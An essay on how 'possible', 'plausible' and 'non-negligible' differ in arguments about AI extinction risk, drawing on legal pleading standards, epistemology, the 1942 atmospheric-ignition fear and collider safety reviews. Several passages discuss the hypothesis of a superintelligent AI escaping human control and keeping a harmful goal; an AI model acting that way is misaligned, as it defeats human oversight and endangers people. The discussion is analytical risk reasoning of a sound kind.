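# Plausible versus Merely Not Impossible: Setting a Threshold for Arguments about AI Risk

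## What "possible", "plausible" and "non-negligible" each claim

People often say that human extinction through artificial intelligence (AI) is possible, or plausible, or that its probability is non-negligible, and they often switch between these terms within a single argument. The terms mean different things, and each claim needs its own kind of support. If two people don't define them, they can agree on every fact and still appear to disagree. One of them can also get the other to accept a weak claim, then argue as if the other had accepted a strong one.

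An exchange in an online forum shows how easily this happens. One participant wrote that human extinction from AI was plausible, and that extinction from supervolcanoes was too. Another objected that humanity's ancestors had survived tens of millions of years of supervolcanic eruptions without any technology, so extinction by supervolcano was "enormously remote, well under 1⁄10,000 this century", and calling it plausible was a mistake. It later became clear that the first writer had used "plausible" to mean any chance at all. In that sense even a chance well under 1 in 10,000 is plausible, so the two did not disagree about supervolcanoes.

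The objector did have an argument, though, and it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that supervolcanoes threaten a lineage with extinction at a constant yearly rate μ. The probability of surviving t years is then e^(−μt). A risk of 1 in 10,000 per century is about one in a million per year, and at that rate a lineage's chance of lasting ten million years would be e^(−10), or roughly 1 in 22,000. Humanity's lineage did last that long, so the true rate is very probably lower. The calculation has weaknesses, since only members of surviving lineages can do it, and an industrial civilization that depends on its harvests may be more fragile than foragers were. But it is evidence about supervolcanoes in particular, and a critic could dispute each step, which isn't possible with the bare statement that there is some chance.

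### Four claims of different strength

A scenario is *possible* if neither logic nor any known fact rules it out. This is the weakest of the four claims. A scenario is *plausible* if some reason specific to it supports it, such as a mechanism that fits known facts or evidence that favours it over the alternatives. Plausibility in this sense is not a number, and two incompatible scenarios can both be plausible, as when two suspects each had a motive and a key. A scenario is *probable* if it is more likely than not, so at most one of two incompatible scenarios can be probable.

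A scenario has a *non-negligible* probability if it is high enough to affect a given decision. The same probability can be negligible for one decision and intolerable for another. A 1 in 1,000 chance of rain is no reason to cancel a picnic, but an airline would stop flying if each flight had a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing.

The probabilities in these debates are mostly *credences*, which are a person's degrees of belief in a claim, expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. This seems to be true of extinction by supervolcano as well as extinction by AI. One participant in the forum thread thought otherwise, arguing that the supervolcano probability would be a frequency, a fact about the world, whereas the AI probability only reflects how little anyone knows. Another replied that the difference is one of degree, because there is no long record of human civilizations that died of supervolcanoes, and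 so both figures come from models. The supervolcano credence does rest on a longer record and a shorter chain of causes, and new information is less likely to shift it far.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The *expected value* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With eight billion lives at stake, a probability of one in a million corresponds to an expected loss of 8,000 lives, not counting future generations. Small credences attract so much attention because a probability that most people would treat as zero in daily life can matter a good deal when the stakes are this large.

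Ordinary usage does not distinguish these claims, and specialist usage may not either. The legal scholar Dahlman (2024), in *What Does It Mean to Be «Plausible»?*, found twelve meanings of "plausible" in writing about legal evidence alone. The weakest is that a hypothesis has a probability above zero given the evidence. In a stronger sense, which he calls "eligible", the probability is clearly above zero but below one half. In another, it is above one half but well short of certainty. A "front-runner" hypothesis is more probable than any rival under consideration, which may be a weak claim if the rivals are all poor. Six further meanings add to one of these judgments that it is a first impression based on general background knowledge, or that further evidence could easily overturn it.

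One meaning on the list concerns a different quantity, P(E|H), which is the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. Lawyers who call a hypothesis a plausible explanation often mean that this probability is close to 1. Dahlman gives the case of a murdered woman with her husband's DNA on her clothes. Investigators would expect to find his DNA there whether he or a stranger killed her, so both hypotheses are plausible in this sense and the DNA does not help to choose between them. Evidence supports the husband's guilt only when it is more likely if he is guilty than if he is not.

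Dahlman warns that people who use a word in different senses fall into what the philosopher Arne Naess called pseudo-agreement, where they wrongly believe they share a view. The supervolcano exchange was a pseudo-disagreement, where the participants wrongly believed they disagreed.

Whether plausibility reduces to probability is itself in dispute. The evidence scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo hold that it does not, and Allen has written that the concept can stay undefined. Dahlman answers that he can state all twelve meanings in terms of probability. He may well be right, but it does not follow that a plausible scenario is one with a high P(H|E). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a credence in the light of evidence, shows why:

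odds of H after the evidence = odds of H before × P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)

The last ratio measures the support for H, but the probability of H depends on the whole product. If the credence in a scenario starts at one in a million and someone finds evidence a hundred times more likely if the scenario is true than if it is false, that evidence strongly supports the scenario but raises the credence to only about 1 in 10,000. A known mechanism is harder to fit into the formula than an observation is, but it can similarly raise a credence without making it large.

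### The triviality argument

Many theorists of rational belief accept a principle called *regularity*, which says that every possibility not ruled out should receive a credence above zero. The main reason is that, by the same formula, a hypothesis with zero credence has zero odds, and multiplying zero by any finite ratio gives zero. Someone who starts there could never learn from evidence, however strong, that the hypothesis was true. Regularity has trouble with some infinite cases (a dart must land on some point of the board, but there are too many points for each to have a positive probability). Scenarios about AI don't raise this problem, and the principle is hard to fault for them.

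Put together with the reading of "plausible" as "any chance at all", however, regularity has an awkward result. Let S be any scenario.

1. Suppose that "S is plausible" means only that S deserves a credence above zero.
2. By regularity, S deserves a credence above zero whenever nothing rules it out.
3. So every scenario that nothing rules out is plausible, and "plausible" has become another word for "possible".
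4. Unless S is certain, nothing rules out its contrary either, and so the contrary is plausible too.

Human extinction through AI this century counts as plausible, but so does humanity's survival, and so does extinction in a disaster that an advanced AI would have averted if people hadn't been too cautious to build one. The word "plausible" doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, and it rules out only those that everyone had already dismissed.

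If "plausible" means only "having a nonzero probability", few careful people would deny that S is plausible, because they would have to be certain that S will not happen in the next hundred years. But the same reasoning shows that S not happening is plausible too, so the claim supports neither side. It also gives no one a reason to discuss S before some other scenario. People need to know how scenarios compare to decide that. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes and about 1 in 10 for AI. A reader may distrust both figures, but they differ by a factor of a thousand, and calling both scenarios "plausible" in this sense leaves that difference out.

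A nonzero probability of an enormous but finite loss is not enough to justify a precaution, because the probability could be so small that the expected loss is negligible. At a probability of one in a million billion, the expected loss from a catastrophe that kills eight billion people is less than a hundred-thousandth of one life. Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on whether the probability is above the break-even point, at which the expected benefit equals the drawbacks, and knowing only that the probability is nonzero doesn't settle this. If the stakes were infinite, any positive credence would be enough, as in Pascal's wager on the existence of God, though critics have long replied that one can imagine other gods who would punish the bet.

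The nonzero reading also appears in careful published work. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends a well-known argument for existential risk from AI against the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon object that the premises use "intelligence" in two different senses. They argue that an AI good enough at everything to escape human control would also be good at ethics, and would presumably notice that it should not kill everyone for a trivial goal.

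Häggström, a mathematician, replies that an AI would judge any proposed change to its goal by the goal it already has, and would therefore usually keep that goal. He allows one serious exception. There might be an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover, and that would compel any agent who knew it to follow it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, and much of his reply fails if it holds.

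He then defines a risk as "a nonzero probability that something will go wrong" and holds that rationality requires a credence in the Tall Order strictly between zero and one. The Tall Order therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe, but not to zero, so the conclusion that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk "should still be treated as correct". If t is the credence in the Tall Order and q is the probability of catastrophe if the Tall Order is false, the overall probability of catastrophe is at least (1 − t) × q, which is positive whenever t is below one and q is above zero.

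The step is valid. It applies regularity, although Häggström does not use the name, and it would protect the conclusion against almost any objection. The conclusion would have been just as correct if he had found the Tall Order 99.9 percent likely. Müller and Cannon would have needed an argument that left no room for doubt, and few philosophical arguments do that.

In a footnote, Häggström says he is wary of calling the probability of an AI catastrophe "nonzero", because the word suggests "very small", and he denies that he is making a Pascal's wager type of argument. His own credence in an AI-related existential catastrophe over the next hundred years is in the region of Ord's 10 percent. This claim is much stronger than the one in his main text, and it is open to dispute. He refers to a book of his own for the reasons. Whether the risk deserves attention depends on the 10 percent and the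 case for it, because "nonzero" would be equally true of a probability of one in a trillion.

### Mechanism and probability come apart

Replacing "above zero" with a higher number would make "plausible" informative again, but it would still conflate whether a scenario has a specific reason behind it with whether its probability is large enough to affect a given decision. A scenario can meet either condition, both or neither.

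| | Negligible for the decision | Non-negligible for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **A specific reason supports it** | One particular ticket wins a lottery with ten million tickets (decision: whether the holder should resign from work today) | A river floods a house on its flood plain within thirty years (decision: whether to insure) |
| **No specific reason supports it** | A cause that nobody has described wipes out humanity next Tuesday (decision: whether to go to work on Wednesday) | A drug of a new type turns out to have some serious side effect that nobody has foreseen (decision: whether to monitor the first patients) |

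A lottery ticket has a clear mechanism for winning. The holder knows how the draw works, that some ticket will win, and that this one is in the drum. But the chance that this ticket wins is still too small to justify resigning from a job. The organisers, however, must have the prize money ready, because the chance that *some* ticket wins is close to one. What counts as negligible therefore depends on the decision, even when the draw is the same.

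The drug is the opposite case. Nobody can say which organ it might harm or how, but earlier drugs have caused harms their makers did not foresee, and that record justifies a high enough credence in "some unforeseen harm" to make monitoring worthwhile. This reasoning is about new drugs in general, so it would apply equally to the next one. Someone can similarly argue that a technology as new and powerful as AI deserves a non-negligible credence in disaster, while admitting to having no particular disaster in mind. That person has not shown any scenario to be plausible. Someone who describes in detail how an AI system could seize a power grid still has to show that this is likely enough to act on.

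### A legal line between possibility and plausibility

American civil courts have had to distinguish explicitly between the possible and the plausible. After a plaintiff files a complaint, the defendant may ask the judge to dismiss it before either side has produced evidence. For fifty years after *Conley v. Gibson* (1957), a judge could dismiss a complaint only if it appeared beyond doubt that the plaintiff could prove "no set of facts" that would justify a remedy. This was close to a nonzero standard, because any complaint that nothing ruled out could go ahead.

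The US Supreme Court gave up that formula in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007). Customers had sued the regional telephone companies that descended from the breakup of AT&T. The customers argued that the companies had all obstructed new competitors in similar ways and stayed out of one another's territories, and had therefore conspired. The relevant statute forbids agreements in restraint of trade, but not similar behaviour without an agreement. The Court held that the complaint should fail because such behaviour is equally consistent with a conspiracy and with each firm looking after its own interests. A complaint needs facts "plausibly suggesting (not merely consistent with) agreement", and without them it "stops short of the line between possibility and plausibility".

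The US Supreme Court denied that this was a "probability requirement". A complaint may proceed even if the judge thinks that proof is improbable and success very unlikely. The opinion also gives an example, accepted by both sides, of facts that would have been enough: several competitors make complex and unprecedented price changes at the very same time, for no other discernible reason. By Bayes' rule, similar behaviour barely changes the odds of an agreement, because it is about as likely without one as with one. Simultaneous and unexplained price changes are much more likely with an agreement, so they would raise the odds even if those started very low. *Twombly* thus comes close to the definition of plausibility as specific support, separate from the size of the resulting probability.

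A complaint that meets this standard only gives the plaintiff access to discovery, the stage at which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. To win the case, the plaintiff must meet higher standards. Before trial, for instance, a plaintiff who alleges conspiracy may have to offer evidence that tends to rule out independent action. The law therefore separates two standards that debates about AI often merge. A *threshold for discussion* is what a scenario must meet to deserve examination, and a *threshold for action* is what it must meet to justify a particular burdensome measure.

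Courts screen claims before examining them fully because examination takes time and money. The US Supreme Court cited a report that discovery can account for as much as 90 percent of litigation costs, and it worried that a plaintiff with a largely groundless claim could use the threat of those costs to extract a settlement. Discussing a scenario takes far less time and money than antitrust discovery. On the Court's reasoning, the threshold for merely discussing a risk could therefore be lower, though not zero, since attention is also limited.

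Two years later, the US Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) extended the standard to all civil cases. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani Muslim arrested by federal agents in the months after the September 11 attacks, spent about six months in the most restrictive unit of a Brooklyn jail. He later sued officials including Attorney General John Ashcroft and FBI director Robert Mueller, alleging that they had approved a policy of holding men like him in harsh conditions because of their race, religion or national origin. The Court found his complaint insufficient by five votes to four. In Part IV.A of the opinion, it required "more than a sheer possibility that a defendant has acted unlawfully", repeated that this is not a probability requirement, and left the judgment in each case to the judge's experience and common sense.

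*Pleading Standards* (2009), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the majority imposed a probability requirement anyway. Iqbal's complaint alleged that officials had classified every Arab Muslim man arrested in the New York area during that phase of the investigation as "of interest", however unrelated he was to the attacks. These facts suggested discrimination, but the majority held that they did not plausibly establish it, "given more likely explanations". The majority reasoned that because the hijackers were Arab Muslims, even a legitimate search for their associates would fall mostly on Arab Muslims. According to the comment, if a judge may dismiss a claim because an innocent explanation is more likely, the plaintiff has to show that guilt is more likely, which is a probability requirement.

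In its defence, the majority may have meant only that a lawful policy would have produced the same pattern of arrests, so that the pattern favoured neither explanation, which was the reasoning in *Twombly*. But in its opinion the majority compared how likely the explanations were. *Pleading Standards* also points out that the justices in *Twombly* could rely on a long line of precedent about parallel conduct, whereas those in *Iqbal* relied on their own sense of what was likely. Justice Souter, who had written the *Twombly* opinion, dissented in *Iqbal*. The objection looks sound to that extent. A judge who must decide whether a claim is plausible, without any further definition, can easily end up asking whether it is the best explanation on offer, which is the "front-runner" sense on Dahlman's list.

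People who judge scenarios about AI can make the same shift. If they dismiss a catastrophe as implausible because a harmless outcome is more likely, they are demanding a probability above one half, which nobody would demand of a house fire. *Pleading Standards* also notes that victims of employment discrimination rarely have evidence of an employer's motives before discovery, so a strict pleading standard stops them from getting the information they would need to meet it. A threshold for discussing risks can do the same harm if people set it so high that only scenarios they have already investigated can meet it.

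### Possibilities that one may properly ignore

A version of this problem arises in the theory of knowledge. Knowing something seems to require ruling out every way one could be wrong, but someone with enough imagination can always think of another. Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, mentions plots by the CIA and hallucinogens in the tap water. These possibilities are far-fetched, but nobody has eliminated them, and if each one defeats a claim to knowledge, people know almost nothing.

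Lewis avoids this problem by adding a proviso. A person knows a proposition if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, *except for those possibilities that we are properly ignoring*. He compares this to flatness, an example from the philosopher Peter Unger. A surface is flat if it has no bumps, apart from those we properly ignore. If someone wants to put a glass on a table, it doesn't help to tell them that the table isn't flat under a microscope. Saying that there is always some chance of disaster is often unhelpful in the same way.

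Lewis gives rules for what a person may "properly" ignore. A person may never ignore the possibility that is actually the case, even if nobody suspects it. They also may not ignore a possibility that they believe, or ought to believe, is the case, and Lewis adds that when a mistake would be especially disastrous, few possibilities are safe to ignore. If two possibilities resemble each other in a salient way and one of them may not be ignored, the other may not be either. This last rule explains why a person does not *know* that a given lottery ticket will lose, however many losing tickets there are. As Lewis puts it, "you just might win". Some ticket will win, and every ticket resembles that one, so the possibility of winning stays open for each ticket, no matter how small its probability. A possibility that blocks knowledge may therefore still be far too improbable to affect what anyone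 should do.

Another of Lewis's rules makes his account a poor guide to which risks deserve discussion. People cannot properly ignore a possibility they are attending to, so mentioning a possibility is enough to make it relevant. A person who says "I know that AI will not kill us all" loses that knowledge as soon as someone brings up a scenario in which it does. Lewis accepted this as a fact about knowledge, which he thought disappears under close examination. (A later paper, *Compartmentalized Knowledge*, argues that his theory does not consistently produce this result.) As a rule for debate, Lewis's rule would bring back the triviality problem, because anyone could make any scenario worth discussing just by raising it.

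For the philosopher Isaac Levi, a hypothesis is a serious possibility for a person if it is consistent with what that person knows (*Serious possibility*, 1979). Levi therefore brings in knowledge before probabilities, whereas the "strict Bayesians" he begins with represent a person's whole state of belief about such hypotheses by a probability function. On Levi's view, a hypothesis can be conceivable without being a serious possibility. For example, it is logically possible that a tossed coin will fly off towards Alpha Centauri, but someone who knows how coins behave gives this zero probability and divides all the probability between heads and tails.

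This means regularity applies to fewer scenarios. If only logic can rule out a scenario, the flying coin and countless other absurdities deserve credences above zero. If knowledge can rule out scenarios too, the coin can have a credence of zero. This brings back the worry that no evidence can raise a credence of zero by Bayes' rule. Levi answers that a person can be certain and still corrigible, because they may later find good reason to give up the belief that excluded the hypothesis, which is a different step from updating a probability. Commentators still question whether certainty and corrigibility are compatible, because it is hard to see why people who are certain that they are right should expect to find a reason to reopen the question.

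Levi's test is useful in arguments about AI because a sceptic can fail it. Someone who says that human extinction through AI is not a serious possibility has to name a known fact that rules it out, and others can then check whether it is really known. The other side, however, needs to show very little to pass. Extinction by supervolcano passes, since nothing known rules out a large enough eruption, and the objector in the forum could have accepted that and still put the chance at well under 1 in 10,000.

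## The 1942 fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere

In July 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, but Teller was already more interested in fusion, the joining of light ones. Enrico Fermi had suggested a year earlier that the heat of a fission bomb could ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and Teller now asked what the same heat would do to the air.

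Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If this energy heated the surrounding air until its nuclei fused too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone. Teller had no evidence that this would happen, but he had a mechanism made up of known physical processes. The scenario was plausible in the sense of having specific support, and his colleagues took it seriously. Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Compton later recalled that both men thought more experiments were needed to confirm that the air would not ignite (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

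Bethe did a first calculation and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed, he said, and Konopinski later did a much better calculation at Los Alamos. By the first test of the bomb, Trinity, in July 1945, the idea had become a joke. Fermi offered bets on whether the test would destroy the world, which annoyed General Leslie Groves, the project's military head. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Groves later decided that the joke had calmed people's nerves.

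### What the calculation compared

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946, a year after Trinity. A fire spreads only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it loses, so they compared the rates of energy production and loss at different temperatures.

The energy gain would come mainly from pairs of nitrogen nuclei fusing into magnesium and helium, which releases up to 17.7 MeV per reaction. (An MeV is a million electronvolts, a unit physicists use for both energy and temperature.) The energy loss would come from electrons in the hot air, which give off X-rays as they pass nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy would escape instead of sustaining the reaction.

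Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic version, they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react. They then divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of energy gain and called the result the "safety factor". It stayed above one at every temperature, which meant that any reaction would lose energy faster than it gained it and die out.

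The safety margin shrank as the temperature rose, which the physicists found disquieting. Its lowest value was only about 1.6, which an engineer might not accept for a bridge. But it fell that low only at just over 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, and as Wiescher and Langanke note, a bomb heats the air to only a few million. Reaching the dangerous range would have required a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres, and even then a further loss of energy, from electrons to light, would have stopped the reaction.

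Bethe (1946) made a similar argument to the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He put the temperature of the air or water around a bomb at about a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even at 20 million degrees, the most likely reactions he considered would replace at most one part in 10²⁶ of the lost energy. He concluded that bombs of the existing type were safe "by enormous margins", but he wanted a new calculation before any test of an improved one.

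LA-602 ends less confidently. It concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but it allows a distant chance that the air could burn in some more complicated way that its model left out. It also calls further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. Teller had told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts at Trinity. He was promoting the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive for making its risk look small, but his point about extrapolation is fair.

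The further work came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. Nobody told the experimenters directly why the data were wanted. They found that fusion was less likely than LA-602 had assumed. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived the fear in 1975, the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory checked again. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel 1975), by the laboratory's director, describes a simulation with a 375-megaton energy source and nitrogen five times as reactive as the pessimistic limit at high energies. The burning stopped after adding less than 2.5 percent to the energy of the source. Batzel also pointed out that stars contain the same ingredients at high temperatures and have shown no sign of unusually reactive nitrogen in billions of years.

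The mechanism was a good reason to examine the scenario, and the examination showed that ignition was too improbable to affect any decision about testing. Someone who dismissed the fear in 1942 because it sounded absurd would have been right about the outcome but could not have explained why. By 1975, a sceptic could pass Levi's test by naming the known facts that rule ignition out.

### Compton's three in a million

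Many accounts of this episode give a probability of catastrophe. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporizing the earth was more than "approximately three in one million", and that it was slightly lower. She also quoted him as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

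Dudley repeated the figure in 1975, and Bethe replied in the *Bulletin* that there had never been such a probability. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) looked for the source of the figure. He found no risk estimate in LA-602 and nothing to derive one from. In 2000 he asked Bethe, through an intermediary, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent knew of no attempt by Compton to correct the article, although a correction would have been easy and a man accused of gambling with humanity would surely have wanted one, so he infers that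 Compton probably did state the figure.

If so, Compton's statement contained two numbers, an estimate of the risk and a limit on the risk he would accept. The evidence that anyone calculated the estimate is very poor, and it is suspicious that it came out just below the limit. Compton could choose the limit without any calculation. With a world population of about 2.3 billion, a three-in-a-million risk corresponds to an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives, fewer than died in the war on an average day. Someone who feared a German bomb might accept that, though the figure leaves out all future generations.

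The figure has since changed in retelling. Horgan gives it as "one in three million", which is a ninth of the original. The mistake would be easy to correct if anyone had a calculation to check the figure against.

Bethe's wording also varied. Shortly after the war, Time quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", which is a weaker claim than "impossible". In his 1946 article, he allowed that some scientists might see a remote chance that theoretical physics was wrong in a way that would invalidate the predictions. Ignition was impossible given the known physics, and the remaining doubt was whether that physics and the argument built on it were right.

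### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include this doubt. They were writing about particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The probability that matters is P(X), and it has two parts:

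P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the total risk. The case in which the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion, so the total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. The total would still be about one in a million if the report had concluded that catastrophe was impossible, because that conclusion depends on the argument being sound.

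A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that top journals get, and retraction catches only some serious errors. Physics may do better than biomedicine, but the safety reviews for colliders also had problems.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, New York, in 2000, two groups of physicists reviewed the danger that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched into more of the same. One group used the rate at which stars explode to argue that the risk was below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 percent, far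 larger than the calculated risk.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case after the collider had been running for five years. The case relied partly on the earth and the visible stars having survived natural collisions of the same kind. But observers exist only where their planet has survived, so they would see much the same evidence even in a dangerous universe. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and calculated that the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, which made the collider look at least as safe as before.

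Kent found a different error in the other group's paper. The group had first described its two-in-a-billion result as 100 million times below what safety required, but a risk 100 million times larger would probably destroy the earth within a few years. They removed the claim after he criticised it but maintained that theoretical arguments were reassuring enough without the numbers. Over the collider's planned ten years, the bound came to two in 100 million, which Kent multiplied by six billion people to get up to 120 expected deaths. He stressed that this was an upper limit and not an estimate, so the actual risk could be far smaller.

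At the more powerful Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the fear was of black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published no probability for this risk, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave one in a talk, less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Anyone's chance of having made a mistake is far greater than that, so the figure is almost no help in estimating P(X).

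### Is the last number invented?

An obvious objection is that the formula replaces a calculated number with a made-up one. The result in the example depends almost entirely on P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If this is 1 in 10, the total risk rises to 1 in 10,000. If it is one in a million, the total falls to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that few people would claim to know this probability. They still think it too bold to set it below 0.15 percent for the Large Hadron Collider without a substantive argument. In their illustration, the probability can be no higher than that if the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 expected deaths are acceptable.

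The objection is right that the formula doesn't measure anything, but not every value is reasonable. A flaw in a safety argument removes a reason to think the catastrophe won't happen, but it doesn't make the catastrophe possible. For a strangelet to cause a catastrophe, for example, strange matter must be stable and able to carry a negative charge, and the collider must be able to make a strangelet that survives long enough to start a runaway reaction. A mistake about exploding stars makes none of these true. For the atmosphere, the direction of likely errors matters too. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had exaggerated the danger on purpose, so many of their errors would have left the air safer than they calculated, as the Oak Ridge measurements confirmed.

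P(X|not A) is still a judgment, though it can be a reasoned one. The formula is useful because it shows which judgment people need to defend. Someone who trusts a figure of one in a billion must accept that P(X|not A) × P(not A) is no larger than that, and few people would say so if asked directly.

The other worry is that every argument might be flawed, so every wild fear gets a probability that no argument can remove. Ord and colleagues consider someone who worries that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the expected losses cancel out. This seems right. A plausible mechanism connects the danger to one option and not the other, which a bare probability can't do. Teller's mechanism connected ignition to exploding the bomb, and nobody could describe one that connected it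 to leaving the bomb unexploded.

Even with a mechanism, the remaining probability can be reduced. If a second, independent safety argument also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both will be flawed in only one case in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the total drops from one in a million to about two in a billion. Giddings and Mangano took a similar approach, arguing first that any black holes would evaporate, then that any that didn't would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and finally that if both claims were wrong, any black hole able to consume the earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. How much such a series helps depends on how independent the arguments are, since one mistake about gravity could undermine several of them.

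Some probability of catastrophe will always remain, which is a problem only for people who demand zero. In 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that, to an outsider, any argument for running "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe looked very weak. Taken literally, this standard would have ruled out every test whatever the calculations showed, because nobody can prove that their own reasoning contains no mistake.

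### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving the lithium-7 in the fuel, and that reaction supplied most of the energy.

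The test shows that P(not A) can be substantial even in physics, among experts who know that mistakes may kill people. The doubt at the end of LA-602 was similar, because it also concerned a process missing from the model. The yield was about two to four times the prediction. An error of that size in the wrong direction would have cancelled the safety factor of 1.6, but it would not have closed the gap between a few million degrees and 100 billion.

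The two calculations also had different aims. The Bravo designers were estimating the size of the explosion, and such an estimate can be too high or too low. LA-602 aimed to show that a fire could not spread even on pessimistic assumptions, which leaves room for mistakes. Bravo is therefore good evidence against trusting a best estimate to within a factor of two, but weaker evidence against a conclusion with a margin of many powers of ten.

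### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

In 2025 Tegmark, by then a prominent campaigner on AI risk, asked AI companies to follow what he took to be Compton's example. He and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that the companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The Guardian's report, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, presents Compton's supposed calculation as the model and again gives the odds as one in three million. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes Tegmark as saying that it isn't enough for companies to "feel good about it", and reports his own figure of 90 percent for the danger from a highly advanced AI.

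It is reasonable to ask companies to state and defend their reasons, but the precedent is a poor one. The physicists calculated a safety margin and, as far as anyone can tell, never a probability. They could calculate the margin because they had an equation for whether the fire would spread, and could either measure each quantity in it or substitute a pessimistic limit. The stars provided a separate check, and researchers at Oak Ridge could measure the fusion of nitrogen nuclei without any risk of igniting the air.

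Nobody has an equation like this for *loss of control*, a situation in which people can no longer reliably predict, steer or stop an AI system. Researchers can test how well people supervise existing systems, but they must extrapolate from the results to more capable ones. Bethe, by contrast, was extrapolating downwards, from the high energies of the laboratory to the lower energies around a bomb. He warned that physicists should be very cautious about extrapolating upwards, "where new phenomena will certainly come in".

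That leaves expert judgment. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board. He expects people to "permanently lose control" of any superintelligence they build before alignment has become more robust. Christiano has reasons for this expectation, which others can dispute, but he didn't calculate it. The philosopher Huw Price, who holds that the bar for concern should fall as the stakes rise, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that people often have to manage risks with imprecise and contested probabilities, since doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to use such estimates, but not to treat them as measurements.

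The formula for flawed arguments also applies to these figures, and it lowers the high ones. Suppose the argument behind Tegmark's 90 percent has a 1 in 5 chance of being unsound, and that the risk would be 10 percent if it were. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 percent. A company that calculated a risk of one in a million would have to raise its estimate, possibly by a factor of thousands. Both Tegmark and the company would be guessing how likely their arguments were to fail, and neither could run an experiment to find out.

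## Huw Price against Nature: should the bar fall as the stakes rise?

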